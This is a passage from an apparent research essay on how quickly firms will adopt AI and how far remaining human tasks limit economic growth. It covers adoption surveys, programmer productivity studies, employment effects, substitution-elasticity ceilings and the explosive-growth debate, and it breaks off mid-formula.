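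Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, output would be about 16% larger than without AI, and growth would never come near 30% a year. He says he is as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it, so his low estimate comes almost entirely from expecting slow adoption and human bottlenecks.

### How far AI resembles earlier technologies

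These estimates assume that AI will spread for the same reasons as earlier technologies and at a similar speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like past technologies. The effects may start gradually and then speed up.

Adopting AI skips some of the steps that delayed earlier machines. Firms can use it on the computers they already have, and developers can improve it for every customer overnight. Running it still requires chips and data centres, but users don't have to rebuild anything the way factory owners did.

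The largest difference would come from a drop-in AI worker, which could fit into an existing job much as a skilled immigrant does. Hybrid corn is the closest historical parallel. A farmer plants it in the same field with the same equipment, and can try it on a few acres first. Its adoption went from 10% to 90% in 4 to 12 years, compared with 15 to 30 years for most of the 265 innovations in a survey that Manuelli and Seshadri cite. If AI can take over jobs without any reorganisation, corn is a better guide to its adoption time than electricity.

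An AI that can do only parts of a job is closer to the electric motor, because someone has to rearrange the rest of the work around it. New companies could shorten the delay this causes, because a start-up that designs its work around AI has no old procedures to replace and can take customers from firms that do. But it starts with almost no customers, and winning half of an industry's customers usually takes many years.

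### Law, liability and trust

Legal responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the tool is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device rules still apply when a doctor uses AI. They think these rules explain why doctors readily use AI to transcribe notes but seldom let it make decisions.

Liability can keep a better system out of use. Suppose an engineer charges $60 to check a design and makes one serious error in 50,000 checks, with each error costing $1 million. A fair insurance premium is then $20 per check, for a total of $80. An AI charges $10 and makes half as many errors, so with fair insurance it would cost $20. But the insurer doesn't know the AI's true error rate. After n checks without an error, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. If it bases the premium on that upper limit, it charges $300 per check after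 10,000 error-free checks. The AI stays more expensive than the engineer until it has done about 43,000 checks without an error.

Many copies of an AI could do 43,000 checks in a day. But an error in a bridge or a tax return may take years to be discovered, and until then no one, including the insurer, knows whether the checks were good. A better model doesn't remove this delay, and the insurer may even have to restart its count of checks because it has no record for the new version. In work where mistakes show immediately, such as much of programming, trust can grow as fast as people use the product.

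Sellers can take on some of the risk. Waymo sells rides rather than software for other companies' taxis, so an injured passenger knows which company to pursue. An AI company could likewise sell finished audits and accept liability for them, if the law let it sign them. Where the law requires a licensed person's signature, legislators would first have to change the law, and they have no deadline for doing so.

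### The range of years the cases support

The deployment gap for half of computer work depends on how fast AI spreads and on how much of the work it already does at the capability date. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes half as long as going from 10% to 90%. Going from 1% to 50% takes slightly longer than going from 10% to 90%.

| Kind of adoption | Historical guide | 10% to 90% of final use | 10% to half of final use | 1% to half of final use |
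|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fits into existing jobs | Hybrid corn | 4–12 years | 2–6 years | 4–13 years |
| Firms have to reorganise | Most past innovations | 15–30 years | 8–15 years | 16–31 years |

Factory electrification took 20 years to go from 5% to half, which puts it in the lower row. The table uses a ceiling of nearly all computer work, and a lower ceiling would lengthen every figure. Including failed technologies would also lengthen the figures, but they are missing from the record because nobody measures their time to 90%.

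Once AI can do half of computer work, 2 to 15 years seems a reasonable estimate of how long firms will take to use it for that much. Even if AI already did a tenth of the work, it would have to spread faster than hybrid corn did where it spread fastest to reach half in less than 2 years. Adoption would take more than 15 years only if most firms had to reorganise and also started from very low use. Such low use is less likely if AI improves gradually, because firms will have used weaker models for years before one can do half the work.

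Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that adoption takes decades is more plausible for medicine, transport and other work where errors can kill people or the law requires a licence. AI could take 20 or 30 years to spread through such work without delaying this milestone, as long as it can reach half of computer work through jobs where no one has to approve its use.

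## Measuring how far firms have adopted AI and what it has changed

How much longer adoption will take depends partly on how much work AI already does. Published figures for companies' use of AI in 2026 range from about 20% to almost 90%, mostly because they measure different things. A firm can count as an AI user even if AI does almost none of its work, and it can give AI a lot of work without selling more. The share of firms using AI, the share of work AI does, and the effect on output therefore need separate figures.

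### The share of firms using AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed's report on a government working paper that uses the same survey gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter. By early August, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to a data dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg.

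Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully answer no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one. The new question therefore covers the office work in which firms are most likely to use a chatbot.

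Survey figures on AI use from before and after the change in question wording cannot be joined into one series. Under the old wording, about 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports 18% under the new wording for November 2025 to January 2026. A logistic curve through those two points would reach 50% of firms by about the end of October 2026, but the actual share in summer 2026 was only a little above 20%.

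Adoption was already speeding up before the wording changed, though. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share under the old wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, finds that it rose by 1.2 percentage points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards. He estimated the date of this acceleration from the data, which makes it easier to mistake noise for a real change.

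### Fitting a curve to the new series

Suppose the share of firms rises from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is roughly what the new question has shown. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(Y/(1 − Y)) rises by the same amount, k, every year. Here

k = [ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82)] / (8/12) ≈ 0.38

The log-odds of adoption are −1.27 at 22%, zero at 50% and 2.20 at 90%. Half of firms would therefore use AI about 3.4 years after August 2026, around the start of 2030, and nine in ten after about 9 years, around late 2035.

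Small survey errors change these dates a lot. If the true rise was from 18.5% to 21.5%, adoption would reach half of firms in 4.6 years, and if it was from 17.5% to 22.5%, in 2.6 years. The second-quarter figure of 21% gives an earlier date than the example. If adoption rose from 18% to 21% in about five months, it would reach half of firms in the spring of 2029 and nine in ten in early 2034.

The ceiling on adoption is also a guess. If only 60% of firms ever find a use for AI, the same rise from 18% to 22% implies that adoption will reach half of all firms in 4.8 years and will never reach 90%. Many American firms are very small, and some may have little office work that AI could do.

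Counting firms can also make adoption look too slow, because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. If that share of workers rises at the same speed, firms using AI will employ half of all workers by about the end of 2027. Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. In a separate survey in November 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen.

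Firms don't expect a sudden jump in AI use. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the number of AI users to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. Their later forecasts were more accurate. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was slightly higher. In the survey rounds up to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, which is close to what the curve predicts.

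The figure of almost 90% comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It is the share of respondents who work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. But more than a third of respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, so the result describes large companies much better than it describes the average firm.

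### How much of the work AI does

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) measures what work AI has taken over, not just whether people use it. In July 2026, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analysing data, which 7.1% of respondents named.

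Most people still use AI for only part of a task. Among those who design software or computer systems at work, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% say it does most or all of the work. That share is below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. People also check what AI produces. They use 66% of its outputs with minor edits or none, but leave only 6% unchanged.

Using AI does not always save time. Workers said that 37% of tasks took less time when AI helped with part of the work, and 53% took less time when it did most or all of the work. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch points out that people may hand over more of a task when it suits AI, so handing over more of the other tasks might not save as much time.

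Another survey makes it possible to estimate the total time saved. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks in their job. Of these, 70% had used it in the previous week, or about 39% of all workers. The bureau asked them how many more hours they would have needed without it:

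| Time saved in the week | Share of those who used AI that week |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

If we take the middle of each range, and six hours for the top group, AI users saved an average of about two hours a week. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving is 0.8 hours a week, or about 2% of a 40-hour week. This is close to the 2.7% estimated from AI companies' revenue, assuming AI costs a tenth as much as a person. Both figures are rough, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as the experienced developers showed in the study Patel mentioned.

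If AI's share of all working hours started at 2% and rose as fast as the share of firms using AI, it would reach half in about ten years. AI would reach the milestone for the deployment gap, half of computer work, sooner. If computer work takes up half of all working hours and AI saves time only there, AI's share of computer work is already 4% and would reach half in about eight and a half years. AI's share of work could also grow faster than the share of firms using it, because firms that already use AI can give it more to do.

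Large companies seem to be expanding their use of AI agents, which McKinsey defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling, and one function was enough, so these figures show where use is growing but not how much work the agents do. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs, including token costs, had held back their use of AI.

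### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is the best place to look for an effect of AI on output. AI models are good at it, programmers adopted them early, and software companies record almost everything their developers do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. It measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

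Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of the increase came from factors other than AI that affected all developers. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over all the months since each developer started, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level.

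The company took ten months to double its output, even with willing managers, no spending limit and about the most favourable kind of work. Few other companies are likely to be quicker. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. Developers may have needed time to learn the tools, but the models were also improving. The researchers tried to separate these causes by looking for a jump in output after each new model was released. A made-up release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from better models.

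AI also moved some of the work to reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some reassurance about quality, but that measure misses many kinds of fault, and some faults take a long time to appear. Output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

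Customers cannot yet use the code in a pull request. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from first drafts to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose an earlier comparison group because many current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

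After adopting all three generations of AI tools, developers produced:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers think human effort limits the later stages, because someone has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it.

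Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces have received more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not increased. The additional apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public activity on GitHub grew in 99% of the 184 economies in its data, but notes that this does not show how much more usable software exists.

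App marketplaces don't include software that companies build for their own use, so the flat figures for app use probably understate what AI has added. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

### Profits and jobs

If AI were making companies much more productive, some of the gain should reach their profits. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The latter share was about the same as the year before, although more organisations were using AI widely. The share that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%. Competition may explain part of this,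 because if rival companies all become more efficient, they may have to pass the savings on to customers.

Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their workforce. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce total employment at their organisation over the following year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%.

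The best-known evidence that AI has already affected jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study that used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could in principle affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier.

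Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing those they had. Young workers' employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to assist with their own work.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Junior employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder remotely. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI affects, so a study that leaves out remote work may attribute its effects to AI. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI alone,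 the junior share of new hires fell by around five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. When they added remote work, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained.

Two other findings support them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

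Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Controlling for remote work reduced the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations only from 18 percentage points to 15. Controlling instead for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9 points, and controlling for education, remote work and interest rates together reduced it to 8, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that AI may affect employment through education, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. But controlling for education would also shrink the gap if demand for young graduates had fallen for some other reason.

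Both studies could be right about their own data, because Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while the Stanford study measures the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. Remote work better explains the early start, while AI better explains a gap that was still widening in 2026, though remote work could also have slow effects. Forked Lightning suggests the two causes may be connected, because remote work split junior office tasks into separate pieces that AI could then take over. The Stanford researchers do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

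The dispute has limited bearing on the deployment gap because, even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would have removed little more than 1% of the jobs in the ADP sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of that sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups.

### Gains that the figures may hide

Small gains now do not prove that AI will have small effects. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Firms have to spend time and money on new procedures, training and software before they benefit. Official statistics count the cost of this work but mostly omit what it creates.

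Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of goods a year. In its first year with AI, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign procedures and train the others, and sales fall to $9 million. The new procedures are worth $1 million to the firm, so it has created as much value as before, but its measured productivity has fallen by 10%. The next year everyone returns to normal work, and the new procedures raise sales to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the true gain is 10%. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

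Research on earlier computers gives some support to this idea. He and colleagues cite evidence that investment in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Their own results partly fit the idea too. Developers gained more the longer they used AI, but their output rose from the start, without a dip.

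Flat productivity is consistent with the J-curve, but also with AI having little effect. Results from the firms that invested first can help distinguish these explanations, because their gains should appear first. The most successful companies in McKinsey's data redesign their work around AI more than others do, but their share of the total has not grown in a year. This is weak evidence against large gains being close, and it would become stronger if the share stayed flat for several more years.

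National statistics also omit part of the AI industry's own output. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this omission understates US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, but other companies make them abroad. When Nvidia also sells them abroad, the statistics omit much of the value its designers created. Epoch AI thinks the understatement could grow to 2 points by 2028.

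Other estimates also find more AI output than the official figures. Goldman Sachs calculated that AI had added about $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which the official figures had counted only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year. Much of that growth comes from better chips and algorithms, so the estimate measures how quickly the supply of AI is growing, not how much its users gain.

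These corrections make the boom in building AI look larger, but they do not show that companies using AI have become more productive, which a short deployment gap would require. Even the extra 2 percentage points that Epoch considers possible by 2028 would leave growth far below 30% a year.

### Which predictions have held so far

Patel argues that AI is little used because it still lacks necessary abilities. If so, it should already do a large share of the work in the few fields where it is good enough, and little elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow to change whatever the models can do. In that case, the share of firms using AI should rise gradually, followed by the share of work AI does and, later still, by output.

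AI's share of the work at the company He and colleagues studied supports Patel's view. AI wrote about 90% of pull requests there by April 2026, and the company's habits did not prevent this within a year of the mandate. Across the American workforce, by comparison, AI saved about 2% of working hours. But the company was unusually keen on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect low-risk work to change first.

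The output figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than Patel's. Programmers have adopted AI quickly and give it a large share of their coding, but releases have risen far less than the amount of code, and the use of new apps has not risen at all. Patel's argument can explain this only if AI cannot yet review and release software well. That may be so, but it would mean that the ability to write code has not made AI a drop-in replacement for a programmer, and that studies that count code overestimate how much of the job AI can do.

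The share of firms using AI has so far risen gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though faster than before 2024. This does not yet settle the argument, because Patel predicts rapid adoption only after the capability date. If the curve fitted to the rise from 18% to 22% continues, about 32% of firms will use AI at the end of 2027. A much higher share soon after the release of models that can do whole jobs would be good evidence that the limits of earlier models had been holding firms back. If such models arrive and the share is still close to 32%, a long gap between capability and deployment becomes much more likely.

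## Working out how much the tasks left to people limit output

Programmers who use AI write far more code but release only about 30% more software, probably because people still have to review the code and decide when it is ready. The whole economy could run into the same problem. Even if AI did nine tenths of all tasks for almost nothing, output would still depend on how much of the last tenth people could complete.

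### A production chain with one slow step

Suppose a firm inspects old buildings, and each inspection has ten one-hour steps. Ten people each do one step, so the firm finishes 40 inspections in a 40-hour week. AI then takes over nine of the steps, such as finding the plans and writing the report, and does them instantly. The remaining step is walking round the building with its owner, which only a person can do.

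If the other nine people leave, the firm still finishes 40 inspections a week, because one person can visit only 40 buildings. If all nine learn to visit buildings, the firm finishes 400. The AI is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from whether the nine people leave or start visiting buildings.

This chain is an extreme case, because no amount of extra desk work makes up for a missing visit. In most businesses, extra desk work would make up for some of the shortfall. Good photographs, for example, might replace a few visits.

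### The ceiling on output

Economists measure how well one task makes up for another with the elasticity of substitution, s. A common formula for combining many equally important tasks is

Y = [average of y^((s − 1)/s) over all tasks]^(s/(s − 1))

Here Y is total output and y is the amount of each task that people or machines do, with both equal to 1 before AI. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes the strict chain. When s is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another, so output has no ceiling.

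Now let AI do a share f of the tasks without limit. When s is below 1, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, so the terms for AI's tasks shrink to zero as their y grows. Only the remaining tasks still count:

Y = [(1 − f) × y^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1)) = y × (1/(1 − f))^(s/(1 − s))

where y is now the amount that people do of each remaining task. If everyone stays in their old task, y is still 1. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the same workforce has only a share 1 − f of the tasks to cover, so y rises to 1/(1 − f). The highest possible output is therefore

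- (1/(1 − f))^(s/(1 − s)) if people stay
- (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − s)) if people move

With s = 0.5, the exponents are 1 and 2. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks, output can rise to at most 10 times its original level if people stay in their current tasks, and 100 times if they all move to the remaining ones. If AI does half of the tasks, the limits are 2 and 4 times.

| Elasticity, s | AI does half, people stay | AI does half, people move | AI does nine tenths, people stay | AI does nine tenths, people move |
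|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict chain) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 37 | 370 |

The elasticity matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for AI. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes 0.61 from a growth model by Epoch AI and reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

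Jones and Tonetti base their choice of elasticity partly on past estimates of how easily machines replace labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. This is good evidence that the elasticity was below 1 for earlier computers, though they could do far fewer tasks than the AI in these forecasts.

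Barnett argues for a much higher elasticity in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He infers it from the pandemic, when people quickly moved work online, and concludes that AI able to do all remote work would at least double the economy and more likely expand it over tenfold. *Comment on Barnett 2025* shows that if the remote workforce grows a thousandfold, output grows by a factor of about 300 with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5 to 3 with an elasticity of 0.5. The pandemic is weak evidence for a high elasticity because it showed that people could do some in-person tasks from home, but not that a thousand times as much remote work would make up for a shortage of nurses.

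### How many AI workers it takes to reach the ceiling

The ceilings assume unlimited AI, and the supply of chips is far from unlimited. The same formula gives the rise in output for a limited number of AI workers. Here s is 0.5, AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, and people who move go wherever they add most:

| AI workers for each person | Output if people stay | Output if people move |
|---|---|---|
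| 1 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 9 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 90 | 9.2 times | 53 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 100 times |

With one AI worker for each person, output roughly doubles whether or not anyone changes jobs. Moving people to other jobs makes a large difference only once AI workers outnumber people several times over. The chips shipped through 2027 would probably run fewer AI workers than there are knowledge workers, so hardware would limit output before the tasks left to people did, at least for the first few years.

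### How fast people can change jobs

Once AI is abundant, the rise in output depends on how quickly people move to the tasks that are left. Output that grows 30% a year for a decade ends up about 14 times as large. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks without limit, reaching that level requires about 4% of the workforce to move when s is 0.5, and about 41% when s is 0.3. If 2% of the workforce moved each year, this would take about 2 years in the first case and 21 in the second. If AI does only half of the tasks, output can't reach 14 times its starting level at any elasticity in the table, however many people move.

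Changing jobs is slow for the same reasons as adopting technology. An accountant who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and a licence, and a hospital has to create the post. Some people would have to move house, and others would rather retire. The formula also assumes that newcomers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the tasks a remote worker could do are worth a third of US output. With s at 0.3, they estimate that unlimited AI for all of those tasks would raise output by only 18%. Their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If all of them moved to the other human jobs and did them equally well, with no extra machines or buildings, the same formula would give an increase of about 48%.

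*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in a model of the years to 2030, in which workers displaced by AI have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The paper was written for the Anthropic Institute, which has no obvious reason to understate AI's effects.

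### Restrepo's case that growth ends up following computing power

The ceiling exists only while people still do some essential task. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens if AI can eventually do all such tasks. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if that work also expands forever or becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

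The formula for the ceiling treats every task as a bottleneck. If the tenth of tasks left to people consisted entirely of hospitality and live music, and Restrepo is right that such work is supplementary, there would be no ceiling. The limit on output therefore depends on both which tasks AI cannot do and how many there are.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any task with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all bottleneck work. Suppose people made all deliveries and AI did everything else. The economy would produce more and more of everything except deliveries, so the value of a delivery would rise until it was worth using computers to make it, however much computing that took.

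After that, people and computers no longer depend on each other. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is output per unit of computing power. People still add to output, but only as much as the computing power needed to replace them would add. As Q grows far larger than H, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the scientific work, output grows faster than computing power but does not explode.

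This result describes the distant future and gives no dates, but Restrepo also considers two ways to get there. If computing is plentiful, AI takes over each task as soon as it is capable of it, so the deployment gap is zero. If computing is scarce, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least computing, and people keep doing the rest until there are enough chips, so the gap consists entirely of the hardware delay. In both cases, firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable, so the model leaves out slow adoption. It also takes the growth of computing power as given, although an economy short of engineers or electricity might be unable to build the chips.

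*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that human work can remain necessary if computing power stops growing, or if AI can never do one essential physical task. Restrepo's conclusion therefore depends on AI eventually doing every bottleneck task.

### The debate on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Assuming that AI can do most or all of what people do, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10–20%.

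Clancy's main evidence is that a century of automation did not speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has 1% more labour. If inventing also becomes 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at about 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

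Besiroglu expects both. Earlier machines did narrow tasks and forced firms to reorganise, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once, and investors can pay for more chips far faster than a population can grow. He thinks output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if AI could never do 25% of tasks. If people move to the remaining tasks, the formula gives a 7-fold rise when s is 0.3, a 10-fold rise when it is about 0.4, and a 100-fold rise when it is about 0.7. If people stay in their old tasks, s has to be about 0.62 for a 10-fold rise and about 0.77 for a 100-fold rise.

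The speed of automation matters as much as the ceiling. With s = 0.5, raising automation from zero to 75% allows output to grow 16-fold. That is 32% a year if it takes ten years, which meets their definition of explosive growth, but less than 3% a year if it takes a century. The same formula with the same ceiling can therefore produce both Clancy's steady growth and Besiroglu's explosive growth.

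Besiroglu also argues that persistent bottlenecks may only delay the explosion, because gains from automating other tasks accumulate in the meantime. With s = 0.5 and all workers moving to the tasks left to people, raising AI's share of tasks from 50% to 55% lifts the ceiling on output from 4 to 4.9 times its original level, while raising the share from 90% to 95% lifts the ceiling from 100 to 400 times.

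Clancy doubts that the last bottlenecks will be removed so easily, because he expects a very large number of small ones. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, audiences want live performers, builders need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. No single obstacle would stop explosive growth, but he thinks all of them together might. Industries without such obstacles may improve very fast, but their products would then become cheap and make up a small share of the economy.

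Besiroglu replies that AI could shorten the wait. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy calls this speculative. Running tests side by side should help with rockets, but if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a trial has to last five years however many patients join it.

### Why some economists expect slow growth even from very capable AI

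Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, agree with Clancy in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings. They suggest that if AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double. The formula gives almost exactly this result if writing is half the economy, s is 0.5 and no writer becomes a builder. If writers moved into construction, output would almost quadruple.

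Their larger point is that AI has to overcome many obstacles together, and overcoming only some of them may achieve little. They list robotics, unwritten know-how, regulation and work that people value because a person does it. Housing, energy, transport and health care, which regulation and physical processes slow down, make up over a third of the US economy. London still employs train drivers, although the technology to replace some or all of them is decades old. Some of their technical evidence is out of date, however, such as a quoted claim that developers had "comprehensively failed" to build AI drivers, which Waymo's taxis have since disproved.

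Jones and Tonetti project growth using a full model that includes bottlenecks. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of bottlenecks.

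These forecasts depend on a questionable measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they themselves call "heroic". Their model also assumes that new ideas are spread evenly across all tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that inventors would focus on the bottlenecks, where profits would be largest. He also notes that AI may help people with the tasks they keep. In the formula, output is proportional to y, so if AI made people three times as fast at the remaining tasks, the ceiling on output would triple.

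Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a bottleneck. The essay predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because of its forecast that robots will be as versatile as people around 2030. Energy shortages could still limit growth after that. Much of this dispute is therefore about the capability date, when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

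### Checking as a bottleneck

People may have to keep checking AI's work long after AI can do the work itself. Suppose someone checks every result, and a person redoes the ones that fail. Using AI then saves money only if

a + v < q × w

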